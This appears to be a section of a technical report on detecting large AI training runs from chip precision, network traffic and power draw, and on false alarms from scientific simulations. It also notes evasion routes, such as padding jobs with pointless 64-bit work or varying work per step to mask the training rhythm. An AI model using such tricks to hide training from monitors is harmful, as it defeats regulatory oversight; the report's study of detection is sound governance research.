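Simulations have traditionally used 64-bit numbers, while training uses far fewer bits. A monitor that could see a chip's numerical precision could use this difference to help tell them apart, but the method is becoming less reliable, partly because chipmakers now devote less of their hardware to 64-bit arithmetic.

*FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems* (Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues, 2026) compares recent accelerators. NVIDIA's B200 can perform up to 40 trillion 64-bit matrix operations a second and about 4,500 trillion 8-bit ones. Its B300 can perform only 1.3 trillion at 64 bits. AMD's MI355X offers 78.6 trillion at 64 bits, but its MI455X offers only 5 trillion. The decline in 64-bit performance is not uniform, since NVIDIA's newer Rubin chip offers 33 trillion and AMD plans a chip for scientific computing, the MI430X,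 for 2027.

Scientists can still get 64-bit results from low-precision hardware by splitting each calculation into smaller ones. The Ozaki scheme does this for matrix multiplication. Its first version cuts each number into slices, multiplies the slices and adds up the results. To use a decimal example, a machine that can only multiply two-digit numbers could find 1,234 × 5,678 by treating it as (12 × 100 + 34) × (56 × 100 + 78) and doing four small multiplications. For 64-bit accuracy, the scheme typically needs seven or eight 8-bit slices of each matrix, which means dozens of low-precision matrix multiplications.

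The second version needs fewer. It scales the numbers to integers and works with their remainders after division by several small numbers. To multiply 23 by 31, for example, take remainders after division by 9, 10 and 11:

| Divide by | Remainder of 23 | Remainder of 31 | Remainder of their product |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 9 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 11 | 1 | 9 | 9 |

The correct answer, 713, is the only number below 9 × 10 × 11 = 990 that leaves remainders of 2, 3 and 9 when divided by 9, 10 and 11. The scheme does the same with whole matrices, using one low-precision multiplication for each divisor. With 8-bit integers, it needs 15 or 16 divisors to match 64-bit accuracy.

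Świrydowicz and colleagues timed this version on matrices with 32,768 rows and columns. With 16 divisors and 8-bit integers, it was 2.0 times as fast as native 64-bit arithmetic on the MI355X and 3.5 times as fast on the B200. On the GB300, which uses the B300 chip, a version with 8-bit floating-point numbers was 67 times as fast as native arithmetic. Most of that gain reflects the chip's slow native 64-bit arithmetic, since the emulated version was only about twice as fast as native arithmetic on the B200.

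Emulation was slower than native arithmetic on the MI355X and B200 for matrices much smaller than 4,096 rows, and it roughly tripled the memory required for the largest ones. It also lost accuracy when the entries of a matrix differed enormously in size, a problem that Schwarz, Anders and colleagues (2025) set out to solve in *Guaranteed DGEMM Accuracy While Using Reduced Precision Tensor Cores*. However, its results were identical to the last bit on all three chips, unlike those of native arithmetic.

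These speed-ups apply only to matrix multiplication, and most simulations do little of it. If multiplication takes 10 percent of a program's time, even eliminating that time makes the program only 1.11 times as fast. If it takes 90 percent, the B200's 3.5-fold speed-up makes the program 2.8 times as fast. Świrydowicz and colleagues found that 64-bit matrix multiplication did not dominate ten of the eleven scientific programs and benchmarks they examined, and they estimate that emulation suits less than 10 percent of scientific computing.

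They work for AMD, which is promoting the MI430X for its native 64-bit speed, and a different choice of programs could have given a different share. Their set has no quantum-mechanical materials code, for example. Jain and colleagues profiled one, LSMS, which uses the accelerator to invert matrices and so may be a better candidate for emulation. Its accelerator was nearly idle between bursts of work, and each iteration lasted tens of seconds, so a code that is well suited to emulation can still look different from steady training.

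### Precision as a detection signal

Besides emulation, scientific programs can use low precision for iterative refinement, which they apply to real problems as HPL-MxP does to an artificial one. Dongarra and Luszczek cite mixed-precision methods for sparse equations and eigenvalues, both common in science, and Schwarz and colleagues cite surveys that describe such methods as becoming mainstream. Heavy use of a chip's low-precision matrix units is therefore not enough to show that a job is training a model, or even that it involves AI.

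Heavy use of 64-bit arithmetic suggests that a workload is not AI training. On the B200, 8-bit matrix arithmetic is more than 100 times as fast as 64-bit, so a developer would have little reason to train a large model in 64 bits. A monitor with a trustworthy counter for 64-bit activity could use it to clear many simulations. The monitor should be more careful with operators who might cheat, because they could run pointless 64-bit work alongside training. On a chip with few 64-bit units, a small amount of this work might be enough to register as heavy use.

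For now, the type of low-precision arithmetic could also help distinguish emulation from AI training. On the B200, emulation ran faster with 8-bit integers than with 8-bit floating-point numbers, whereas developers train mainly with floating-point numbers. Integer activity might therefore point to emulation, though some inference also uses integers. But NVIDIA cut integer speed sharply on the B300, where emulation was about eight times as fast with floating-point numbers as with integers. *DGEMM with Ozaki Scheme I/II on FP4 Tensor Cores* (2026) extends the scheme to 4-bit floating-point numbers. The difference between emulation and training is likely to disappear as emulation moves to the formats that chipmakers favor for AI.

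Emulated arithmetic might also produce a periodic pattern. Each emulated multiplication begins by splitting the matrices and ends by reassembling the result, and both stages depend more on memory speed than the multiplications between them do. At the speed measured on the MI355X, multiplying matrices with 32,768 rows takes about half a second. A program that repeated this could alternate between heavy computation and memory-bound work about twice a second, much as training alternates between its forward and backward passes and the optimizer update. This is an inference from the timings, and a test set should include such a loop to check it.

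New hardware can also change how ordinary simulations use a chip. Świrydowicz and colleagues measured 131 pieces of scientific code on the MI350X and MI355X, where memory speed limited most of them. They project that 64-bit arithmetic would instead limit about 50 of the 131 on Rubin and about 100 on the MI455X. The same simulation could then keep the arithmetic units busier and use memory less intensively. A false-positive rate measured on one generation of chips may therefore not hold for the next, even if the scientific programs stay the same.

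## Network traffic: simulations compared with training

*Tools-CC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark suite for communication software, reports that scientific computing and AI have markedly different communication patterns. How much a monitor can rely on this difference depends on the type of simulation and how much of the traffic the monitor can see.

### Training traffic

In data-parallel training, the chips add up their gradients at every step. For a model with 7 billion parameters, a full set of 16-bit gradients is 14 GB.

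Sending all 14 GB from each chip to every other chip would be wasteful. Avesani, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *The Life of a Token*, describe a common alternative that arranges p chips in a ring:

1. Each chip splits its gradients into p chunks.
2. The chips pass chunks around the ring, adding their own numbers as they go, until each chip holds the complete sum for one chunk. This stage is a reduce-scatter.
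3. The chips pass the completed chunks around the ring until every chip has all of them. This stage is an all-gather.

A chip sends p − 1 chunks in each of the two stages. If M is the total size of the gradients, then:

bytes sent per chip = 2 × (p − 1)/p × M

For the 7-billion-parameter model, this comes to 24.5 GB with 8 chips and almost 28 GB with 1,024.

The two stages together make up an all-reduce, but developers can also run them separately so that each chip stores only part of the model between uses. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this arrangement, in which an all-gather assembles the parameters for the forward pass and a reduce-scatter distributes the summed gradients after the backward pass. If the chips discard the assembled parameters after the forward pass, they need another all-gather for the backward pass, which raises the total to about 42 GB.

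Splitting a model across chips adds other kinds of traffic:

- **Tensor parallelism** divides each layer among several chips. They typically combine their intermediate results twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass. In an example by Avesani and colleagues with a small model on eight chips, this means a 50 MB all-reduce every 1.5 milliseconds in the forward pass and every 3 milliseconds in the backward pass. Developers usually keep these chips in the same machine, where connections are fastest.
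- **Pipeline parallelism** places different layers on different chips. Each chip sends its results to the next one and later receives gradients back. In the same example, 50 MB crosses each boundary in each direction per batch.
- **Expert parallelism** is for mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many subnetworks. Since the subnetworks sit on different chips, any chip may need to send tokens to any other. The chips do this with an all-to-all, which *Distributed Hybrid Parallelism for Large Language Models* (2026) defines as an operation in which every participant sends a distinct message to every other.

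In *NIXT*, Jia, Das and colleagues (2026) logged the collectives, operations in which a whole group of chips takes part, during a training run of Nemotron-4 340B. The model has 340 billion parameters, and the run used 2,048 NVIDIA H100s with data, tensor and pipeline parallelism. Reduce-scatter accounted for 58.5 percent of the bytes and all-gather for 41.2 percent, while all-reduce and broadcast together made up less than 0.4 percent. A detector that looked only for large all-reduces would have missed this run.

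The run divided each copy of the model among 64 chips, so each chip held about 5.3 billion parameters and, at 16 bits per gradient, 10.6 GB of gradients. Traffic per chip can therefore be similar for a 7-billion-parameter model and one almost 50 times larger. The software also broke the exchange into pieces. Most large messages between machines were 13 to 27 MB, and the same few sizes recurred throughout the run.

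### Climate models

Neighboring regions in a simulation exchange the values at their edges. This halo exchange often accounts for most of the simulation's communication overhead, according to *Leveraging Caliper and Benchpark to Analyze MPI Communication Patterns* (2025).

*Leveraging MPI RMA to optimise halo-swapping communications in MONC on Cray machines* (2020) gives message sizes for an atmospheric model running on 32,768 processor cores. Each process held a block of 16 × 16 × 256 grid points. For each physical quantity, it sent 64 KB across a face of the block and 4 KB across a corner. The model tracks many quantities, so each process sent about 23 MB per time step. A GPU would normally hold a larger block than a single core, so it would send fewer but larger messages.

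Spectral models, including ECMWF's main forecasting model, also represent the atmosphere as a sum of waves. Converting between grid values and waves requires a Fourier transform along each line of latitude, which needs every point on that line. If each chip holds a patch of the globe, the chips must first rearrange the data so each has complete lines. This rearrangement, called a transpose, is an all-to-all exchange. If 100 chips hold 1 GB each, every chip sends 10 MB to each of the other 99, or 990 MB in total. The model needs several transposes at every time step.

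### Molecular dynamics

In molecular dynamics, each chip sends its neighbors the positions of atoms near the edge of its region. *Union* (2024), a tool for simulating network traffic, models LAMMPS, a widely used molecular dynamics program, running as 2,048 processes. The modeled run uses small all-reduces and direct messages of 4 bytes to 135 KiB.

Electric forces act over long distances, so a chip can't calculate them exactly by exchanging data only with its neighbors. Many simulations spread the charges over a mesh and find the forces with Fourier transforms, which require an all-to-all exchange. A mesh with 256 points along each side and 8 bytes per point takes up 134 MB. Divided among 64 chips, that is 2.1 MB per chip, and each chip sends about 33 KB to every other chip in a transpose.

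These exchanges recur very quickly. A simulation that covers 100 nanoseconds a day in steps of two femtoseconds takes about 580 steps a second.

### Lattice quantum chromodynamics

Lattice quantum chromodynamics (lattice QCD) calculates how quarks and the force between them behave on a four-dimensional grid of space and time. A chip that holds one block of the grid has up to eight neighbors, two in each dimension.

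Suppose the block has 32 sites along each side, so each face has 32³ = 32,768 sites. If the program sends 12 single-precision numbers per site, or 48 bytes, each face takes 1.6 MB and all eight take 12.6 MB. *Scaling Lattice QCD beyond 100 GPUs* (2011) illustrates a formulation of the theory with six numbers per site, which would halve these figures. The paper's program exchanges data only along the dimensions in which it has split the grid, so a chip may have as few as two neighbors.

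Lattice QCD programs spend much of their time solving large systems of linear equations. In each round, the solver exchanges faces and then uses an all-reduce to check its progress. This all-reduce involves every chip, as in data-parallel training, but it adds up only one or two numbers. At 16 bytes, it is nearly a billion times smaller than the 14 GB of gradients in the training example.

### Telling the patterns apart

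The table combines the measured traces with the worked examples above.

| Feature | Training | Climate models | Molecular dynamics | Lattice QCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message size | 13–27 MB between machines (Nemotron-4) | 4–64 KB (MONC); about 10 MB in a large transpose | Up to 135 KiB (LAMMPS) | 1.6 MB per face |
| Who communicates | Chips holding the same part of the model, plus pipeline neighbors | Neighbors, plus larger groups for transposes | Neighbors, plus larger groups for long-range forces | Up to eight neighbors |
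| Interval | Often a second or more between gradient exchanges | Varies widely | Milliseconds | Milliseconds |
| Bytes in collectives | Most | Few, except in spectral models | Few, except for long-range forces | Almost none |

Message size alone does not reliably distinguish simulations from training. Boyle, Chuvelev and colleagues (2017), in *Accelerating HPC codes on Intel® Omni-Path Architecture networks*, timed the halo exchange of a lattice QCD program with messages from 49 KB to 25 MB. At 96 bytes per site, these sizes correspond to blocks with 8 to 64 sites along each side. The largest messages fall within the range that Jia and colleagues measured for training, and accelerators with more memory can hold larger blocks, which require larger messages.

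The interval between exchanges can also make a simulation look like training. A climate model with a one-minute time step that simulates 100 days per day of computing takes a step every 0.6 seconds, close to the one-second training step that some power-based detectors look for.

A communication matrix, which shows how much data each pair of processes exchanges, is more informative. *Pipit* (2023), a tool for analyzing parallel programs, gives an example in which the traffic lies along the matrix's diagonal, suggesting that processes communicate mainly with near neighbors. However, the chips in a ring all-reduce also send data only to their neighbors in the ring. A lattice split along one dimension could look similar, because each chip would also have two partners. Splitting the lattice in all four dimensions gives a more distinctive pattern.

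The share of bytes in collectives is probably the best single feature, but there are exceptions. Chunduri, Parker and colleagues, in *Characterization of MPI Usage on a Production Supercomputer*, analyzed more than 100,000 jobs run in 2016 and 2017 on the US supercomputer Mira and a smaller companion system. MPI, the Message Passing Interface, is the standard communication library for scientific computing. Some of their findings do not fit the usual picture of simulations:

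- Collectives took 66 percent of the time that Mira's jobs spent communicating.
- Almost half of Mira's jobs used no direct messages between pairs of processes.
- All-reduces of 256 bytes or less were the most heavily used operation, but nearly 20 percent of jobs used all-reduces of at least 512 KB.

Mira had no GPUs, and the jobs came from programs for major scientific projects, so most of the large all-reduces were probably not neural-network training. A detector that flagged any job with an all-reduce above 512 KB could therefore flag about a fifth of such a workload. But 512 KB is about 27,000 times smaller than 14 GB. Training software splits its gradients into many messages, so a detector should add up all the data that the chips reduce in one cycle.

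The detector should also measure communication in bytes instead of time. A tiny all-reduce can take a long time because every process has to wait for the slowest one. The share of total time spent communicating doesn't help much to distinguish simulations from training either. Jia and colleagues cite 20 to 40 percent as common for distributed training, and Mira's jobs spent about 34 percent of their core-hours in MPI.

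The clearest sign of large-scale training is gigabytes of reductions per chip, repeated every few seconds for days. Ordinary climate, molecular dynamics and lattice QCD programs don't normally produce this combination.

### Harder cases

Mixture-of-experts models and Fourier transforms both use all-to-all operations, and their messages can be similar in size. Suppose a chip processes 8,192 tokens, each represented by 4,096 16-bit numbers. Sending each token to one expert moves about 67 MB, or about 1 MB to each chip if the experts are spread evenly over 64 chips. That message size falls between the 33 KB and 10 MB of the transpose examples.

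Mixture-of-experts messages may vary in size, because the model chooses experts for each token, while the transpose in a Fourier transform usually repeats the same sizes. But some AI software pads its messages to a fixed length, so a better test is the gradient exchange, which mixture-of-experts training needs and a Fourier transform does not. An all-to-all alone can't establish that a model is being trained, because mixture-of-experts models also use it during inference.

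Adjoint codes can add up gradients as large as those in training. A seismic inversion with a billion unknowns in single precision has 4 GB to combine, the same as a 2-billion-parameter model with 16-bit gradients. But an inversion's updates can be minutes or hours apart, while a training run may update its model every few seconds. A monitor may need to record for hours to measure this interval, because a recording of a minute or two might capture only one large gradient sum.

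Communication software doesn't distinguish training from simulations either. AI developers usually use NCCL, NVIDIA's library for collectives, but some simulation programs can use it too, including VASP, which calculates the properties of materials. Conversely, Boyle and colleagues ran a gradient sum for machine learning over MPI, on a cluster where they also tested lattice QCD. A rule that treated NCCL as proof of training, or MPI as proof of science, would flag some simulations and miss some training.

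### What different monitors can see

A monitor can get network data from the communication library, switches or simple byte counters. Each source provides a different amount of detail.

| Information | Library log | Switch flow records | Byte counter on a port |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of operation | Yes | Only by inference | No |
| Message size | Yes | Approximately | No |
| Who communicates | Yes | Yes, between machines | No |
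| Interval between exchanges | Yes | Yes | Only with frequent readings |
| Traffic inside a machine | Yes | No | No |

Library logs give the most detail, and recording them adds little overhead. Jia and colleagues measured a slowdown of less than 2 percent with the NVIDIA tool they used. But the operator controls the software that produces these logs, as it does with chip-counter readings. A tool for NCCL also does not record MPI traffic.

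Switches are harder for a cloud customer to tamper with. Their flow records typically give the source, destination, size, start time and duration of each transfer, but not its contents. The records omit traffic inside a machine, which made up 29.6 percent of the collective bytes in the Nemotron-4 run, including the tensor-parallel exchanges. They also don't label operations, so a reduce-scatter appears as a series of transfers between pairs of chips.

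A byte counter on each network port records almost nothing that distinguishes training from simulation. Suppose the 7-billion-parameter model exchanges gradients every ten seconds. Each chip sends 28 GB per exchange, an average of 2.8 GB a second. A lattice QCD program that exchanges its 12.6 MB of faces 222 times a second has the same average. A counter read once a minute would show about 168 GB for both.

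More frequent readings could reveal some of the difference between the two jobs' traffic. Sending 28 GB takes at least 0.56 seconds at 50 GB a second, the speed of a common type of network link. The training job might therefore show a burst every ten seconds, while the lattice job's traffic looked steady. But training software often sends gradients while the backward pass is still running, which spreads out the burst.

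High network use is not conclusive evidence of AI training, and neither is a high average. In tests by Boyle and colleagues, the tuned halo exchange reached about 82 percent of the network's peak speed, and the tuned gradient sum reached 70 percent. Both programs used the network heavily because their developers had optimized them.

### Evidence from recorded traffic

Flow records can reveal a lot about a job once a monitor knows that it is training. Jiang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *LLMPrism*, built a system to diagnose slow training jobs on a commercial platform. It works in three main steps:

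1. It groups GPUs that exchange data, then merges groups that occupy the same machines. Each resulting group counts as one job.
2. It uses the gaps between transfers to find the training steps. Within a step, if a pair of GPUs exchanges transfers of only one size, the system normally labels the traffic as pipeline parallelism. If the sizes vary, it labels the traffic as data parallelism.
3. It treats the end of each burst of data-parallel traffic as the end of a training step and reconstructs the job's timeline.

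The system used one minute of records to identify 19 training jobs on 2,880 GPUs. In five other jobs with 1,024 GPUs each, it correctly labeled every pair of communicating GPUs as data-parallel or pipeline-parallel. Its reconstructed timeline for another 1,024-GPU job was within 0.3 percent of the job's own records.

These results do not give a false-positive rate for simulations. The system treats any group of GPUs exchanging data as a training job, which is reasonable on a platform built for training. At a research center, it would count every simulation that spans several machines as training. The later steps might reject some of them. A lattice QCD program with equal faces, for example, would probably appear to have pipeline traffic but no data-parallel traffic, though Jiang and colleagues did not test this.

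Scientific programs also appear to have communication patterns distinct enough to tell them apart. *Multiclass classification of distributed memory parallel computations* reports an F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall, of 90 percent across 29 classes of program. The result predates large language models and does not show how often a detector would confuse scientific programs with training.

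A direct comparison of simulations and training needs recordings of both. *ATLAHS* (Shen, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) provides a collection that includes training runs for Llama and mixture-of-experts models on up to 256 GPUs, and runs of the weather and climate model ICON, LAMMPS and other scientific programs with up to 1,024 processes on 64 machines.

In these recordings, the AI jobs ran on recent NVIDIA GPUs and the scientific jobs ran on older machines without GPUs. The two groups also used different networks. A detector trained on these recordings could therefore score well by recognizing the equipment instead of the type of work.

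The ATLAHS software can replay training jobs and scientific jobs on the same simulated network, and Shen and colleagues did so with Llama and LULESH, a fluid dynamics program. This removes the difference in networks but not in processors. The scientific jobs would still have the long pauses between messages that come from running on a slower machine, unless the researcher rescaled the pauses using measurements from GPUs. Running both kinds of job on the same GPU cluster would give more reliable results.

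## Power draw: profiles and rhythms that resemble training

A detector that monitors a cluster's power can compare how much the cluster draws with what training normally draws, or look for the rhythm of training steps. Scientific codes could cause false alarms with both methods, but researchers have much better measurements of how much power these codes draw than of its rhythm.

Power measurements can identify familiar programs quite reliably. *Catch Me If You Can* (2020) monitored a rack at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and recognized programs with precision of up to 97 percent and recall of 95 percent. *Recognizing HPC Workloads* distinguished a fixed set of benchmarks using external power measurements. Its F1 score was 98 percent for versions that used OpenMP, which runs parallel threads in shared memory, and 85 percent for versions that used MPI. A training detector has a harder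 task, because researchers keep running programs whose power draw nobody has recorded.

### Job profiles from two US supercomputers

Govind, Bhalachandra and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Power Signatures of HPC Workloads*, compared simulations with machine learning on Perlmutter, a supercomputer at the National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center. The simulations typically had higher average power draw, so a detector that treated high average power as a sign of training would have tended to flag them first.

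The machine-learning jobs also showed periodic changes in power, which Govind and colleagues attribute to the transitions between epochs, or passes through the training data. An epoch of 10,000 one-second steps lasts almost three hours, so this pattern repeats far less often than the training steps do. It may also be of little use for detecting the training of large language models, because developers often go through most of their data only once.

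Oak Ridge National Laboratory has studied many more jobs. Karimi, Sattar and colleagues (2024), in *Profiling and Modeling of Power Characteristics of Leadership-Scale HPC System Workloads*, took a sample of jobs that ran on its Summit supercomputer in 2021. Their software processes each job as follows:

1. It averages the power of each node (one computer in the cluster) over ten seconds, then averages across all the job's nodes.
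2. It splits the job into four equal periods and counts the rises and falls of various sizes in each. Together with average and median power, this gives 186 features.
3. A neural network compresses the features into ten numbers.
4. A clustering program groups jobs whose ten numbers are similar.

This produced 119 classes containing about 60,000 jobs. Karimi and colleagues sorted the classes into compute-intensive, mixed and non-compute groups, each with a high-power and a low-power half. Most machine-learning jobs and most aerodynamics jobs were in the high-power, compute-intensive group. The comparison is coarse because it labels jobs by scientific field, so some of the machine-learning jobs may have been inference, and because jobs in the same group can belong to different classes.

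The clustering program started with about 200,000 jobs, of which 140,000 fitted no cluster or fell into one that was too small or too varied to use. A signature check that cleared only jobs with a familiar power profile could therefore leave most of a research center's work unexplained.

Neither result tests a detector that looks for the training step. Averaging over ten seconds almost completely removes a once-a-second cycle, so two Summit jobs with the same profile could have had very different rhythms.

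### Which simulations Minos puts beside training

Jain and colleagues built Minos to predict how programs respond to limits on chip speed. They recorded power much more often, every one to two milliseconds, on AMD's MI300X accelerator. Minos divides each reading by the chip's rated power and discards anything below half the rating. It then calculates the share of readings in each band, such as 1.2 to 1.3 times the rating. Minos treats two programs as similar if their readings fall into the bands in similar proportions.

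Jain and colleagues divided the programs into three groups. The table leaves out the graph-analysis programs.

| Group | Training | Inference | Scientific codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-spike: most readings above the rated power | ResNet-50 image classifier on ImageNet | LLaMA2 with large batches | LAMMPS; LULESH with a large problem; LSMS |
| Mixed | LLaMA2-7B; ResNet-50 on small images | LLaMA2 with small batches; OpenFold protein prediction | LULESH with a smaller problem; MILC with a larger one; DeePMD |
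| Low-spike: most readings below the rated power | None | LLaMA3 with small batches | MILC with a small problem |

The paper's summary table and main text group LSMS, the larger MILC problem and ResNet-50 on ImageNet differently, and the table here follows the main text. LSMS also doesn't fit neatly in the high-spike group, since half its readings were below the rated power.

The fluid dynamics code LULESH and the lattice QCD code MILC are the clearest examples of physics codes that fall in the same group as language-model training. DeePMD is a less clear example because its settings include batch sizes, which suggests that it was actually training a model to fit a force field.

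The closest match between a physics code and a language model involved inference. When Jain and colleagues added Qwen1.5-MoE, a mixture-of-experts model, its nearest neighbor by power was the physics code MILC with the larger problem. The distance between the two was 0.01, where zero means identical proportions. Jain and colleagues separated the three groups at a distance of 0.72.

Problem size can move a program from one group to another, as it did with LULESH and MILC. One recording of a program is therefore not enough to show that a detector handles it correctly.

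These groups are a warning for detectors that rely on the level or spread of power. They are less informative about rhythm because Minos does not use the order of the readings. A program that alternated between high and low power every second would get the same profile as one that ran at high power for an hour and then low power for an hour.

### Molecular dynamics and other simulations

Recent measurements show that power draw varies widely among simulations. Afzal, Li and Panzlaff (2026), in *Modeling and Chasing the Energy-Efficiency Sweet Spots in Modern GPUs*, ran two molecular dynamics packages, GROMACS and AMBER, on four types of NVIDIA accelerator. They also ran FIRESTARTER, a stress test designed to draw as much power as possible.

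FIRESTARTER drew as much power as the chip's limit allowed. Many of the simulations drew less, including 5 of the 11 AMBER problems on the H100 and H200. The AMBER problems ranged from 304 atoms to more than a million. The smallest can't keep a large chip busy, because the chip spends much of its time starting tiny pieces of work. Larger problems generally drew more power, so a detector with a power threshold could flag a simulation of a virus but not a simulation of a small protein run with the same program.

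Godoy, Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Energy Usage in Exascale-Ready Portable Science Applications*, measured two other codes, including QMCPACK, which calculates the behavior of electrons in materials. In its main stage, QMCPACK averaged 173 to 192 watts on an H100 rated at 400 watts, while the counter for how busy the chip was averaged 73 to 84 percent. A detector that read both power and the busy percentage could detect that power was low for such a busy chip, but one that read only the busy percentage could mistake QMCPACK for training.

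The astrophysics code Castro drew more power as its simulation of an explosion developed. Castro adds finer grid cells where the physics requires them, and power rose with the number of fine cells until both leveled off. This gradual rise might help distinguish Castro from AI training in a recording of the whole job, but a recording made only after power leveled off would not show it.

*Understanding Power and Energy Utilization in Large Scale Production Physics Simulations Codes* also found that processors often draw much less than their rated power in real scientific work. This is compatible with the Perlmutter result, since machine-learning jobs can fall even further below the rating. Neither high nor low average power reliably distinguishes training from simulation.

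### Tracking the training step from a building's power

A building's power meter measures the combined draw of all the jobs running inside, so a detector needs a feature that is still visible in the total. Kimpson and colleagues use the training step, which they assume repeats between 0.5 and 1.5 times a second in large-scale training.

The rate drifts during a run, because overheating or network congestion can slow the whole cluster for seconds or hours. Kimpson and colleagues therefore use a Viterbi tracker, a method that radio and sonar engineers use to follow a faint tone as its pitch changes. It works on five minutes of power readings:

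1. Cut the readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each.
2. For each frame, measure how strongly the power varies at 23 frequencies between about 0.3 and 1.7 hertz (cycles per second).
3. Calculate the contrast at each frequency, which is the logarithm of its strength divided by the median strength in that frame.
4. Choose one frequency per frame to make a path through all 36 frames. The path earns the contrast at each frequency it passes through and loses one point for each step to a neighboring frequency.
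5. Find the path with the highest total, and divide the total by the number of frames.

Suppose a signal has a contrast of 3 in three successive frames but moves up by one frequency before the last. A path that follows it scores (3 + 3 + 3 − 1) ÷ 3 = 2.67. A path that stays at the original frequency, where the contrast in the last frame is zero, scores 2. Random fluctuations rarely line up this well, so their best path scores lower. In one simulated example, inference scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91.

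Kimpson and colleagues tested the tracker on 200 simulated five-minute recordings with a large training run and 200 with inference instead. Both sets also contained four small training runs and four fine-tuning runs in the background. With the threshold set to allow false alarms in 1 percent of the recordings without the large run, the tracker detected every large run when the rate drifted by up to 0.4 hertz, and 96 percent at the largest drift. A simpler test for a fixed frequency detected 98 percent with no drift but only 23 percent at 0.4 hertz.

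The 1 percent rate is a setting that Kimpson and colleagues chose, so it does not predict the rate at a research center.

The meter must take at least two readings a second and average each one over no more than half a second. When each reading covered a full second, detection fell to 32 percent. The half-second limit could rule out some of the power counters built into the chips. According to Godoy and colleagues, the NVIDIA reading they used is an average over one second.

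### The day-long test

To judge a whole day of readings, Kimpson and colleagues combine the results of successive five-minute windows. They compare each window's score with those of 5,000 simulated windows that contain no large training run:

p = (1 + number of reference windows that score at least as high) ÷ 5,001

evidence = 1 ÷ (2√p)

They multiply the evidence from successive windows and raise an alarm if the product exceeds 1,000. An ordinary window with p = 0.5 multiplies the product by 0.71, while an unusual one with p = 0.01 multiplies it by 5. Five consecutive windows with p = 0.01 would therefore raise an alarm, but ordinary windows lower the product again.

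In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, the test raised three false alarms, a rate of 0.15 percent (95 percent confidence interval 0.05 to 0.44 percent). A simpler rule that counts suspicious windows raised two false alarms, but it caught fewer training runs and requires the regulator to decide in advance how long to observe.

The day-long test mainly helps against operators who hide training by varying the amount of work in each step. The most effective version Kimpson and colleagues tried hid the run in up to 73 percent of windows, but the day-long test still caught 87 percent of such runs. In a small experiment, the trick also nearly doubled the computation needed for training.

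But combining windows does little to prevent false alarms from a simulation with a steady rhythm. If a window scores higher than all 5,000 reference windows, p is 1/5,001 and the evidence is about 35. Two such windows give a product of about 1,250, so a simulation that produced them at the start of monitoring would trigger an alarm after ten minutes.

### Five loads that aren't training

Kimpson and colleagues also tested this weakness by simulating the power draw of five loads that aren't training. They combined the tracker's score with seven other measures, such as how closely each cycle matched the average cycle. One rule added up seven of the eight measures, another weighted all eight by logistic regression, and a third, a random forest, used the shape of the power signal. All three separated training perfectly from ordinary inference.

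They then set each rule to a false-positive rate of 1 percent on inference and applied it to 200 five-minute recordings of each load.

| Load | How the researchers simulated its power | Sum | Logistic regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Training that discards every update | Identical to training | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gradients without an optimizer update | Training with a much smaller drop in power between bursts | 97% | 100% | 100% |
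| Non-AI program running in a loop | Training with half-second ramps between high and low power | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Power controller switching up and down | A square wave at 0.4 hertz | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Inference requests arriving at regular intervals | Inference that rises and falls by 50 percent at 0.9 hertz | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Each rule flagged at least 97 percent of the recordings of every load. A power meter doesn't record what a program is for, so if two programs produce the same power signal, any detector that uses only that signal will flag them equally often.

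Knowing the amount of power as well as its rhythm does not settle whether a computer is training a model, because power depends on both the number of operations per second and the energy each one takes, and a meter measures only their product. Faster readings would not distinguish ordinary training from a program that trains but discards its updates, since that program still performs the update. They might help rule out real simulations, which usually have no optimizer update.

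The percentages don't apply to actual scientific computing, because all five loads were synthetic and none came from a real scientific code. The researchers made three of them, including the non-AI loop, by copying or modifying the simulated power draw of training. The test shows that a code with this rhythm would trigger the detector, but it doesn't measure how many codes have it.

Real hardware and software produce some of these rhythms. On a single A100, Kimpson and colleagues measured a cycle of 0.31 to 0.45 hertz that came from the chip's own power controller and appeared whenever the load varied. This cycle would probably fade in a large cluster because the controllers on different chips aren't synchronized. Across 10,000 chips, their combined swing should be only about 100 times that of one chip, while a synchronized job's swing would be 10,000 times as large. Inference can also be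 periodic. In a recording by Jain and colleagues, each round of LLaMA3 inference took about 3.2 seconds, which gives a frequency of 0.31 hertz, just inside the tracker's range.

### Scientific codes with a once-a-second cycle

A simulation's power draw falls in the training band of 0.5 to 1.5 hertz if it rises and falls once every 0.67 to 2 seconds. This cycle could come from the individual time steps or from a task the simulation repeats after a certain number of steps, such as writing output.

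Cielo, Birang and colleagues (2026), in *Node-Level Performance and Energy Characterization of Flagship Science Applications*, measured how fast several codes ran on one node of SuperMUC-NG Phase 2, a German supercomputer, using the node's four Intel accelerators. Dividing the size of each problem by the measured speed gives the average time per step. LAMMPS, for example, simulated 3.5 million atoms at 500 million atom-steps a second, so each step took an average of 7 milliseconds.

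| Code | Problem | Time per step | What could repeat every 0.67 to 2 seconds |
|---|---|---:|---|
| GROMACS (molecular dynamics) | 250,000 atoms | 0.6 ms | A task every 1,100 to 3,200 steps |
| GROMACS | 11 million atoms | 27 ms | A task every 25 to 70 steps |
| LAMMPS (molecular dynamics) | 3.5 million atoms | 7 ms | A task every 100 to 280 steps |
| AthenaK (merging black holes) | 9.4 million grid cells | 1.6 s | The time step itself |
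| AthenaK | 147 million grid cells | 25 s | Only shorter phases within a step |
| OpenGadget3 (cosmology) | 34 million particles | 72 s | Only shorter phases within a step |

The smaller AthenaK problem would keep the 288 blocks of the largest run, but each block would have 32 cells along each side instead of 80. With 24 cells along each side, a step would take about 0.66 seconds, so steps would repeat at about 1.5 hertz. AthenaK is therefore the code here whose time steps could most easily match the rhythm of training.

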